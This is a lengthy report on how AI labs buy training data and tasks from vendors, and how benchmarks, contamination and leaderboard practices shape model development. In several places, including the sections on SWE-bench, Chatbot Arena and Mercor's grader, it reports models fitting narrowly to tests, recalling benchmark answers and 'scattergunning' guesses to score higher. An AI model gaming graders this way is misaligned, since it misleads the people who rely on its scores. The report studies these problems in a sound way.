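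The labs' job advertisements partly contradict Siddharth's claim. Anthropic's own engineer is expected to identify valuable tasks, and OpenAI's program manager is supposed to find gaps in the company's data. Both could still ask vendors for help. Anthropic's engineer also designs evaluations with experts in each field, some of whom may come through vendors, and at least one large lab has paid Scale to test its model. A limited version of the claim is therefore plausible, in which labs pay vendors to test their models and use the results along with their own to decide what to train.

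There is better evidence that labs and vendors design data together once a lab has chosen a subject. Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 虎嗅网 that they jointly design some datasets, which only one lab can then use. Foody described how such a project might begin. The customer wants to lead a particular leaderboard, and Mercor estimates how many tasks that would take and how much the result is worth to the customer. In this example, the lab chooses the score it wants, often on a public benchmark that somebody else designed, and Mercor proposes the training material.

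Software companies can help define targets too. Anthropic has worked with Benchling, which makes laboratory software for biologists, and OpenAI has worked with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think these companies probably often help create environments or tasks, because they know the unusual cases in their own products best.

People who follow the market disagree about whether joint design is becoming more common. In *Who Will Win the RL Environment Market—and Why*, the investment firm Wing argues that labs will increasingly prefer "thought partners" who help them invent new kinds of environments over vendors who build on request. Cai agrees that many researchers "do not know what they want" and can be persuaded. But he says that by January 2026 many top labs had begun to prefer raw data, because newer vendors kept delivering poor environments.

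The venture investor and Cai both have something to gain from their accounts. The investor benefits if environment startups become indispensable, and Cai offers to help vendors improve their data. They may also be describing different suppliers, since a lab can design an experiment with a few trusted researchers at one startup and buy only raw records from twenty others.

### Tasks that vendors choose themselves

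A vendor has the most freedom to choose the target when it builds something before it has a buyer. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on its own datasets, which it sells to several customers. Younger AI developers generally prefer these ready-made datasets to custom work. Mercor chooses the subject of each dataset, hires the experts and approves the scoring criteria before the developer sees anything.

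Mercor still has to guess what labs will buy. According to Cai, labs that want ready-made data have usually already decided what kind is valuable to them. A catalogue may therefore reflect a vendor's past orders, and the vendor may pass the largest labs' priorities on to smaller developers. This is an inference, since Mercor hasn't said how it chooses subjects.

Mechanize gives the most detailed account of how people at a vendor choose individual tasks. It tells job applicants that a single engineer thinks of each task, writes the grader and studies why models fail, all in about a week. Engineers have "a lot of autonomy", although colleagues review each task. The main requirement is that the task reveal an important ability that current frontier models lack. A lab's contract may also limit the task's subject.

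The engineer's opinion of good work becomes part of the grader. Mechanize likes tasks that a model fails because it ignores a project's existing coding conventions, or because it settles an important design question without asking the people affected. It rejects tasks that a model fails because the grader required a name the model had no way to determine. These standards are sensible, but Mechanize chose them, and a model trained on the tasks will learn to meet them.

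Mechanize's output is small. If 30 of its roughly 35 staff each finished a task every week, the company would make about 130 a month. Foody says one lab might buy 50,000 from Mercor. Mechanize's tasks are probably much larger than most of Mercor's, so the count understates their influence. Even so, a lab could train on every Mechanize task and get most of its training material elsewhere.

Vendors can also make important choices while filling a lab's order. In July 2025, Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet listing which websites Surge's workers could and could not use while helping to train Anthropic's models. According to *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025), they could use Bloomberg, Harvard University and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, among others, but not *The New York Times* or Reddit.

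Anthropic said that Surge had made the list "without our involvement" and that it hadn't known the document existed, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Surge declined to comment on that point. Anthropic had a reason to distance itself from the list, but if its account is right, a vendor decided which sources could inform the training of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic learned of the list from a journalist. Surge also gave workers written safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, on how chatbots should handle subjects such as medical advice, hate speech and violence, according to Futurism.

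### Mechanize's goal of automating all work

Most vendors present themselves as suppliers to other companies' research, but Mechanize has a public goal of its own. At its launch, it said it would make work environments, benchmarks and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". Its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu later said he wanted this to happen "as fast as possible", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025), which quotes The New York Times. The launch drew heavy criticism online (Dyos, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, Fortune, 2025). Besiroglu had previously co-founded Epoch AI.

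Mechanize's tasks reflect its goal. The company said in its launch announcement that models would have to learn to coordinate with other people and handle long tasks with no clear criteria for success. It now shows applicants an example task in which the model has to discuss a visual bug at length with a simulated colleague.

But Mechanize doesn't train models itself and can only sell what labs are willing to buy. It says it is currently concentrating on software engineering, and Kourabi and Patel say this is the kind of environment labs want most. Foody, from another vendor, said that labs want to automate "everything in the economy" in fields such as corporate law, and he expects simulated coworkers to become a major part of training. Mechanize's goal therefore seems close to what labs already want, at least by his account. Better evidence of independent influence would be a case where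 Mechanize built tasks that no lab had asked for and then persuaded a lab to train on them.

### What labs can and can't check

Labs and vendors have what economists call a principal-agent problem. The lab (the principal) pays the vendor (the agent) to act on its behalf, but the vendor has its own interests and the lab can't fully check its work. The lab wants a more capable model, but it usually pays for tasks, and a task can satisfy the contract without teaching the model anything useful.

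By Foody's own figures, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 in wages. At a price of $2,000, that leaves $500 for everything else. If the expert finishes in six hours, wages fall to $900 and the remainder rises to $1,100. Sometimes the expert has worked efficiently, but the vendor also has a reason to accept rushed work if the lab won't notice.

Vendors face the same problem when they check their contractors' work. Cai writes that people are even better at reward hacking than models, "especially when they're paid $20/hr". A request may pass from a researcher to the lab's data team, then to a vendor's project manager and finally to someone like Katya, who doesn't know its purpose. Because labs keep their priorities secret from rivals, the people doing the work don't know them either, and have to guess what the lab would prefer when the instructions are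 unclear.

Some facts about the data are hard to verify after delivery. In the talk published by AI Engineer, Cai alleged that vendors routinely sell exercises invented by hired experts as records of real work. A lab may struggle to tell the difference by reading the files, particularly when its researchers don't know the profession.

The most direct way to check data is to train a model on it and see whether the model improves. This is expensive, but affordable for a large order. Mercor spent about $500,000 on computing to train an open model on 1,800 of its tasks. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, so the computing would have added about 14% to the bill. A smaller batch costs less to test, but its effect is harder to distinguish from chance. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that developers have started comparing models trained with and without particular datasets, and have blacklisted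 vendors whose data was a mess.

A lab can use such a test to check whether the data raises a score, but not whether the tasks represent the profession well, especially if the same vendor's experts also wrote the test. Labs can probably judge that more easily in programming, because their own staff write software every day. In law or medicine they depend more on the vendor's experts, so vendors probably have more influence over what counts as good work in those fields. Cai similarly argues that, with evaluations, vendors can mislead buyers most easily when the researchers are not experts in the subject.

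A vendor that wants repeat business has reason to do good work and to keep finding new weaknesses in a lab's models. A lab that has bought tasks on one branch of law won't buy the same ones again, so the vendor has to offer tasks on another. Over time, this could draw the lab into subjects it hadn't planned to prioritise, but it could also reveal real gaps the lab would have missed.

### Exclusive sales and shared tasks

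A vendor that owns a set of tasks can sell it to one lab exclusively or to several. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five, so a set that would otherwise cost $100,000 would cost an exclusive buyer $400,000 to $500,000.

| Labs that buy the shared version | Revenue from shared sales | Revenue from one exclusive sale |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $300,000 | $400,000–500,000 |
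| 5 | $500,000 | $400,000–500,000 |
| 8 | $800,000 | $400,000–500,000 |
| 10 | $1,000,000 | $400,000–500,000 |

Selling to more than five labs therefore brings in more than even the higher exclusive price. Delivery costs raise that threshold slightly. If each delivery requires $20,000 of technical support, the vendor nets $80,000 from a shared sale and $480,000 from the higher-priced exclusive sale. It then needs six shared buyers to match the exclusive sale and seven to earn more.

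The four-to-five multiple may reflect the number of large buyers. If about five companies account for most spending, as insiders estimate, a vendor that sells exclusively to one of them gives up about four other large sales. This inference rests on two founders' estimates and a rough count of customers, and actual contracts may set prices differently.

Exclusive contracts should usually pay better for vendors with few customers. Most environment startups have between one and three, and Kourabi and Patel report that most do sell exclusively. Anthropic is often a new company's first customer and gets exclusive rights. Mercor has many more potential buyers for each dataset, and Foody argues that it would make little sense for ten labs each to build the same thing. Surge may have an even larger market, since Kourabi and Patel think it also sells to Chinese labs.

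Selling to many labs is harder than it first appears. In *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, andersonbcdefg imagines a company that makes ten environments a year and sells each to five labs, but doubts that it could last. He or she expects competitors to copy the easy ideas, free environments to improve, and models to eventually generate training data for any skill they have already learned. If a vendor takes a year to find its sixth buyer, its tasks may have become too easy by then.

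Where vendors do sell the same tasks to several labs, those labs train their models on the same work and penalise the same mistakes. If 3% of a shared set of 1,000 tasks reward a wrong answer, every buyer gets the same 30 faulty tasks. A lab can alter what it buys, and 虎嗅网 describes how 100,000 purchased items might become 300,000 variations. But changing a task's names and figures doesn't correct a faulty scoring rule. Younger developers are probably more exposed to these faults than the largest labs, because they buy more ready-made data and have fewer people to check it.

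## How do outside benchmarks steer development?

A popular public benchmark gives every lab the same target. Labs publish their scores on it, their researchers try to raise those scores, and data vendors sell tasks that resemble the ones in the benchmark. People in the industry have described each of these steps, but labs don't publish the tasks they train on, so it is harder to know how much of their training these steps account for. A higher score also doesn't establish that a model has improved at anything besides the test.

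### From a published score to a training task

A benchmark gains influence when labs start reporting their scores on it. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in August 2024. It became a standard part of new model announcements, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Customers use benchmarks too. Replit, whose AI agent builds software for people who don't write code, uses its own benchmark to select the models behind its service, according to Catasta's *ViBench 2.0* (2026). A lab whose model does badly on that benchmark could lose Replit's business.

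Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever*) that researchers "take inspiration from the evals" when they decide which RL environments to build. They want the model to score well at its release, he said, so they ask what training would help. He thought this happened inadvertently and might explain why models pass hard tests but still make basic mistakes, such as fixing one bug by bringing back another. This is an informed insider's view, but Sutskever had left OpenAI the year before, based part of his account on what he had heard about other companies, and didn't describe any particular lab's training.

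Vendors have copied the format of well-known tests. One founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments started as simple tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, in which a model edits a code repository until a set of tests passes. The founder said they were becoming more like an engineer's actual work, with issue trackers and code editors. Prime Intellect, a startup that runs a public exchange for environments, has offered bounties for new ones, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Will Brown of Prime Intellect said in a talk published by AI Engineer that contributors had adapted benchmarks for reinforcement learning by adding new data or examples.

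An outside benchmark can begin to steer development within months of its release. In May 2026 Meta released ProgramBench, which gives a model a program it can run but not read and asks it to write new code that behaves the same way. The company Vetto has since built 50 tasks on the same premise. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* presents them as a fairer test and also describes such tasks as valuable for reinforcement learning, because their many automatic checks can reward partial progress.

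Training a model on tasks that resemble a test can raise its score even when the questions are different. *SWE-Bench++* (2025) describes a system for turning open-source code into SWE-bench-style problems. Its developers trained small models on successful attempts at these problems, then tested them on 300 problems from SWE-bench Multilingual. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 5 after training on about 5,000 examples from an older collection. It solved 11 when the mix included 145 of the new examples, and 20 when it included 800. A larger model went from 12 to 25. These scores are low, and the models may have improved less at other programming work because the training and test problems had the same format.

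Some customers buy data to rank higher on a leaderboard. Brendan Foody gives the example of a lab that asks Mercor how many tasks it would take to reach first place. 虎嗅网 also reports rumours in China of companies buying questions to climb the rankings, but names nobody.

### Who makes the influential benchmarks?

Labs can only compete on a few tests at a time, so the people who make the popular ones have unusual influence. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, tried to measure how concentrated that influence is. They used a Stanford catalogue of 418 models and a registry of 248 benchmarks maintained by the company Evidently AI, as it stood in June 2025. They gave each benchmark a score based on how often researchers cite it and how many stars, a kind of public bookmark, programmers have given its code on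 GitHub:

influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + stars)

With natural logarithms, a benchmark with 1,000 citations and 5,000 stars scores 9.0, with 6.9 from citations and 2.1 from stars. Ten times as many citations would raise the score only to 11.3. Cebrian and colleagues divided each score equally among the institutions where the benchmark's authors worked, so two institutions would get 4.5 each for the first benchmark. An institution therefore gains more from helping to make several fairly popular benchmarks than from helping to make one famous one.

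By this measure, one institution out of 424 held about 31% of all influence, the top three held almost half, and the top ten held more than 60%. By comparison, the most prolific model developer had made 17% of the models. The United States, China and the United Kingdom produced 83% of the benchmarks.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The paper gives a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for total concentration, of 0.89 in the text and 0.675 in a table. It also reports a second index, the sum of every institution's squared share, as both 0.042 and 0.020. An institution with a 31% share would alone add 0.31², or 0.096, to that sum, so the 31% can't come from the same calculation as either figure. If 0.042 is right, the largest share is at most about 20%. The data on where the authors worked is also less certain because an AI model inferred it. Influence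 is probably concentrated, but the paper doesn't establish how much.

Google, Microsoft and Stanford had the most connections to benchmarks and their authors. OpenAI came tenth, and no data vendor was in the top ten, so in mid-2025 vendors probably had more influence through the training data they sold than through their own public tests. However, the registry includes only public benchmarks and predates some of the vendors' best-known ones.

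Cebrian and colleagues argue that a few widely used tests let people compare models but may lead labs to neglect abilities the tests don't cover. In a simple simulation of how researchers choose benchmarks, steadily adding new tests reduced concentration on a few benchmarks far more than discouraging the use of old ones.

### Why a score can rise

A model's benchmark score can rise for three main reasons. The model may have become better at the kind of work the benchmark is supposed to represent. It may also have learned the benchmark's format, most common subjects or grading rules without improving as much at the work itself (narrow fitting). Finally, test questions or their answers may have leaked into the training data, so the model partly remembers them (contamination).

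Researchers can tell these apart by giving the model other tests. In their pure forms, the three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Published questions | New questions in the same format | Similar work in a different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Score rises | Score rises | Score rises |
| Narrow fitting | Score rises | Score rises | Little change |
| Contamination | Score rises | Little change | Little change |

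Sutskever explained narrow fitting by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student.

Contamination can happen without anybody intending to cheat, because developers collect enormous amounts of public text and code that may include a benchmark's questions. OpenAI recommends that benchmark makers protect their files with passwords and include canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that developers can search for and filter out. Testing a model on a lab's own servers can also expose the questions to the lab. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmark site, therefore has a rule that a model can appear on its leaderboards only the first time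 its developer encounters the questions. Keeping a test private also helps, but somebody still has to hold the questions, which led to a dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath.

A benchmark score often rises for more than one reason. If a lab buys thousands of legal tasks to win a legal benchmark, its model may learn patterns specific to that benchmark and also learn more law.

### Humanity's Last Exam

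Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, for example, have risen greatly with no clear cause. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, made the exam with Scale AI. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% in the paper that introduced it in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools.

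The two scores come from different conditions. The models in the original paper answered without tools such as web search, so part of the gain may come from the tools. Most of the exam's questions are also public, so a model with web access might find an answer posted online. This would be a form of leakage even if the question had never been in the model's training data.

The first score was also low by design. The exam's makers tried candidate questions on leading models and rejected the ones the models could answer. Suppose two models can each answer half of a large pool of questions, and which questions one gets right is unrelated to which the other gets right. If the makers keep only the questions the first model gets wrong, it will score 0% on the finished exam and the second will score about 50%. Real models tend to make many of the same mistakes, and the makers used several models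 as filters, so the effect must have been much smaller. But some of the early gains could have come from models that differed from the filter models without being better.

Filtering can't explain most of the rise from 8% to 74%. Models plainly became much better at difficult academic questions over those 22 months, but over the same period labs built new models, expanded RL, gave models more time to reason and bought more data from experts. Public scores come from finished models, so they don't show how much each change contributed. To measure the effect of the bought data, a lab would have to compare models trained with and without it, as some developers do when they check vendors' work.

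The exam's makers have since released a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. The top score on Scale's leaderboard was 60.6% in October 2026. This score isn't directly comparable with the higher one in Anthropic's announcement, because the two come from different questions and possibly different settings.

### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The evidence about SWE-bench Verified is much better. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, tested whether models could fix bugs that programmers had reported in 12 open-source projects. Some problems were impossible or unfair, so OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems from the set and kept 500 for the Verified version. When OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) announced the new set, the best AI agents could solve about 20% of the original problems. By early 2026 the top score on Verified was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

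OpenAI then examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 82 of the problems (59.4%) had material faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because the engineers reviewed only problems that o3 had trouble solving. Still, those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, barely above the top score at the time.

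The most common fault, in 35.5% of the 138 problems, was a test that required details missing from the instructions. One required the solution to contain a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the problem description. For example, one programmer's original fix solved three bugs and the tests checked for all three, but the problem described only one.

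These faults favor a model that has memorized the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, a web framework, had added this setting around version 4.1.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. For some problems, each model could reproduce the real fix or exact details of the problem's wording. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the problem's ID number. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same.

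OpenAI's experiment found contamination but didn't measure how many points it added to scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* by disguising the code. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, but left the bugs in place. A function name containing "QuerySet", for instance, might become "LedgerSuite". Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The same disguise didn't lower scores on newer problems, written after the models' release, although the models had to do more work. The drop on SWE-bench Verified therefore wasn't simply due to the disguise making the problems harder, and familiarity with the old code had probably raised the original scores.

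Familiarity can be a real advantage. A programmer who already knows Django will fix Django bugs faster, and so will a model. But most companies' code isn't public, so a score inflated by familiarity will overstate how much a model can help them. Chen and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap models, and the effect may be larger or smaller for the strongest ones.

OpenAI recommended that developers across the industry switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark made by Scale AI, which sells training data. The Center for AI Safety also adopted the benchmark, as its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows.

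Scale had tried to prevent contamination. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a benchmark with 731 public tasks, 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups, and 858 tasks that Scale holds back. The public code has licences that require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms, which Scale expected to discourage labs from training on it. GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public tasks and 14.9% on the tasks from startups' private code, while most top models were scoring above 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

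OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise came without new training. Scale's leaderboard later listed GPT-5 itself at 41.8%, probably because Scale had removed a spending limit and let models take up to 250 steps instead of 50.

OpenAI audited this benchmark too, estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The engineers it hired flagged 249 of the 731 tasks. For about 69 of those, their most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. The other 180 mostly had unclear instructions or overly strict tests, which can make a correct solution fail. A model that scored 80.3% failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 36 of those 180. It may have guessed the hidden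 requirements or remembered the original code, or the faults may not have mattered much.

Scale now publishes a second version, and top scores on it are already close to the maximum. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 99.4%, and the next two models were within 0.3 points, a gap smaller than the margin of error. The top score on a harder subset was 98%.

### The newer coding tests

Models score much lower on some newer tests. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks, such as correcting bills and calculating taxes, taken from private code that the company licensed from other businesses. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score at 38.8%, compared with its 99.1% on the second version of SWE-Bench Pro. Labs fitting their models to SWE-bench-style problems could explain the 60-point gap, but the new tasks may also be harder. With only ten tasks, each accounts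 for a tenth of the score.

The coding company Cognition has published scores for the same models on versions 1.1 and 2.0 of its own benchmark, FrontierCode. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks from more projects, and its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
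| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

Every model's score fell on the new version because the tasks are harder, but some fell far more than others. SWE-2 was less than five points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and more than 21 points behind on the new one. Its developers may have tuned it for problems like the old ones, or it may do poorly on large tasks.

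Replit's benchmark could eventually help distinguish these explanations. Models must build 17 web products through a long series of requests, and a product counts as finished only if it passes every check. The three strongest models pass up to 98% of the individual checks but deliver a fully working product at most 65% of the time. Catasta published eight of the products and held back the other nine. Across three releases of one model family, the success rate on the public products has risen from 3% to 53%. If later models improve much faster on the public products than on the held-back ones, narrow fitting or contamination will be the likely reason.

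### Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The company behind it, LMArena (now Arena), had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models by December 2025. The test has no fixed list of questions that could leak, but labs can still fit a model to it by learning what visitors ask and which answers they prefer.

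Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta privately tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. The abstract of the paper's later conference version refers to Meta only as "one provider".

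Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because some versions will get lucky votes. If random error typically moves each score by 5 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 10 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives a similar figure of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against the other model. This advantage is small and disappears as new votes arrive, but it could change the order of closely matched models.

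If the versions really differ, the lab can pick the one visitors like best. LMArena considers this a benefit, since a good test should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if visitors' votes reflect quality, but visitors may also reward length, confidence or cheerful formatting. Surge AI says that Meta tuned a version of Llama 4 for the leaderboard, and that this version answered a question about the time with bullet points and emojis. Surge also checked 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge sells carefully selected human ratings, so it has an interest in discrediting votes from the public.

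Developers also get data from Arena. When a visitor's question goes to a company's model, the company can keep the question and train on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. LMArena objected that open models' true share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it said the paper had claimed. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because Singh and colleagues counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%, and the two groups add up to 38.6%.

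Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training models on mixtures with different amounts of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, it won 49.9%, a relative improvement of 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but ArenaHard's questions come from Arena, and the experiment does show that a lab with more Arena data can do much better on questions of that kind.

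Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Cohere began the study after noticing that its model appeared less often than others. LMArena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that it had recently tested nine unreleased models for Cohere.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly and to state in its policy that every developer may test several versions. It also said that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will label the published score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to set a strict limit, for example three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently. LMArena's plan included neither.

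## How much does bought data change what a model can do?

Training an open model on one or two thousand of a vendor's tasks can raise its pass rate on new tasks of the same kind by about 11 percentage points. Scores on several related tests rise by 2 to 8 points, while scores on tests of academic knowledge barely change. Vendors and their partners ran these experiments, and they compared the trained models with the same models before the extra training, never with models trained on cheaper data. Nobody outside the frontier labs knows how much bought data has improved the labs' own models.

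### Training experiments with vendors' tasks

Surge AI built an environment called CoreCraft, a simulated online shop for computer parts where a model handles customer support. The model has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies. In one task it has to notice that a customer's case doesn't fit the motherboard, recommend another case and work out the new total.

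In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 1,000 of these tasks. GLM 4.6 attempted each task 16 times. A language model scored every attempt by the share of rubric criteria it met, and the RL algorithm GRPO adjusted the weights. After one pass through the tasks, the pass rate on 150 held-out tasks had risen from 25.37% to 36.76%, or about 17 more tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33.49% on the same test.

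All six authors work at Surge, which sells environments like this one. They split the tasks at random, so the held-out tasks use the same shop, tools and policies as the training tasks, and Claude had not been trained in that shop. Some of the gain may also come from learning to score well with the grader rather than to do the tasks better. Mehta and colleagues argue that specific, factual criteria make the grader reliable, but they don't report how often it is wrong.

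Mercor has published a longer series of experiments, all of which test models on the 480 tasks of APEX-Agents, its benchmark of consulting, banking and legal work. The training tasks have the same format as the benchmark but use different fictional companies, which makes this a harder test than Surge's. For the first experiment, Mercor worked with Applied Compute, a startup that trains models for other businesses. Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026), in *Expert data drives model performance*, report that training on 874 tasks nearly doubled GLM 4.6's pass rate from 3.8%, a gain of at most 18 of the 480 tasks.

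A month later the two companies trained the newer GLM-4.7 on almost 2,000 tasks. The resulting model, Applied Compute: Small, led the benchmark in corporate law with a pass rate of 26.6%, according to *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026). It ran code in 98% of its attempts, compared with 19% for the original GLM-4.7, and averaged 43 steps instead of 72. The original had often repeated broken commands or failed to open the right documents.

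Mercor and the team behind SkyRL, a free RL program from Berkeley, ran the most detailed experiment, described in *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, on 1,928 tasks.

| Vendor and date | Model | Training tasks | Held-out tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, February 2026 | GLM 4.6 | 1,000 | 150 | 25.4% | 36.8% |
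| Mercor, January 2026 | GLM 4.6 | 874 | 480 | 3.8% | Nearly double |
| Mercor, September 2026 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1,928 | 480 | 16.1% | 27.3% |

Mercor's conclusion that "algorithm choices mattered less than the data" is based on an unfair comparison. It compares the 3.9 points gained from the best single change to the algorithm with the 10 to 12 points gained from training as a whole, which takes both data and an algorithm. A fair comparison would also keep the algorithm fixed and replace Mercor's tasks with somebody else's.

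The same experiment shows how much a score can rise without any training. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and Mercor's had faults. One tool for editing slides, for example, returned nothing even when it had worked. Repairing such faults and adding a few aids raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 22.7% to 28.7%, roughly as much as one pass through the training tasks would have. If Mercor had made these changes during training instead of before it, the gain might have been attributed to the data.

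Another reason for caution is that Mercor measured the gains above before it replaced its grader in September 2026. It made the change because the old grader could not reliably mark down "scattergunning", in which a model lists several possible answers without committing to one (Mercor, 2026). Applied Compute: Small's final answers were on average three times as long as GLM-4.7's, which would have helped its score if the grader rewarded extra guesses. Foody and colleagues considered the increase in length moderate, and noted that GLM-4.7 often replied only that it couldn't find the files.

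Applied Compute gives data less credit in its account of a legal project. It trained GLM-5.1 for Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, and tested it on Harvey's benchmark. The share of rubric criteria the model met rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, which Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) attributes to "full-stack optimization". But the model met every criterion on only 12.6% of tasks, according to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*. A lawyer would still have to find and fix something in the rest.

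### How far does the training carry over?

If RL improves a model only at the kinds of work it has practised, labs must buy tasks for every job they want it to do, and vendors' choices directly affect what models can do. If practice in one field helps in many others, labs can buy tasks in fewer fields and depend less on any one vendor.

Mercor's Brendan Foody said in The Verge's *Feeding the machine* that reinforcement learning (RL) has "a limited generalization radius", so labs need tests for everything they want to improve. Foody (2025) had earlier predicted in *Welcome to The Era of Evals* that RL would let models master any evaluation, and that the main obstacle to automating the economy would be building enough evaluations. Mercor sells evaluations, so both claims favour its business.

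Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has no such product to sell, reached a similar conclusion. He told The Verge that if the labs were right about general intelligence, their need for human data would fall as models improved. Instead they are spending more than ever on it, and Kang expects high-quality human data in each field to be the main bottleneck.

Rising spending is weak evidence that bought data mainly improves the skills it covers, because a lab would also buy more data if each purchase improved many abilities at once. Labs' specific requests are stronger evidence. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told The Verge that the company had received a request for woodworking data. A lab would have little reason to order that if it expected training on programming to make its model good at everything.

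The strongest evidence on the other side comes from maths and programming. According to Barber and Denain, OpenAI's o1 learned to reason through problems in those two subjects and then did better on a much wider range of tests. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has compared o1 with OpenAI's other models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) to put results from many benchmarks on a single scale. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149 on Anthropic's version of the index.

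These models had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before RL begins. Kourabi and Patel also say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o. So the 22-point rise came almost entirely from what OpenAI did after pretraining. Not all of the rise was transfer from maths and code, because many popular benchmarks test maths and programming directly, and labs had begun training on other kinds of tasks in the meantime. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths problems are easy to make, but that training on them carries over less well to other abilities.

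The vendors' own experiments suggest that the data improves models on a wider range of tasks than Foody's phrase implies. Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, tested Applied Compute: Small on three other benchmarks, and Mehta and colleagues did the same for their model.

| Test | What the model does | Vendor | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
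| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | Surge | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | Mercor | 26.5% | 34.6% |
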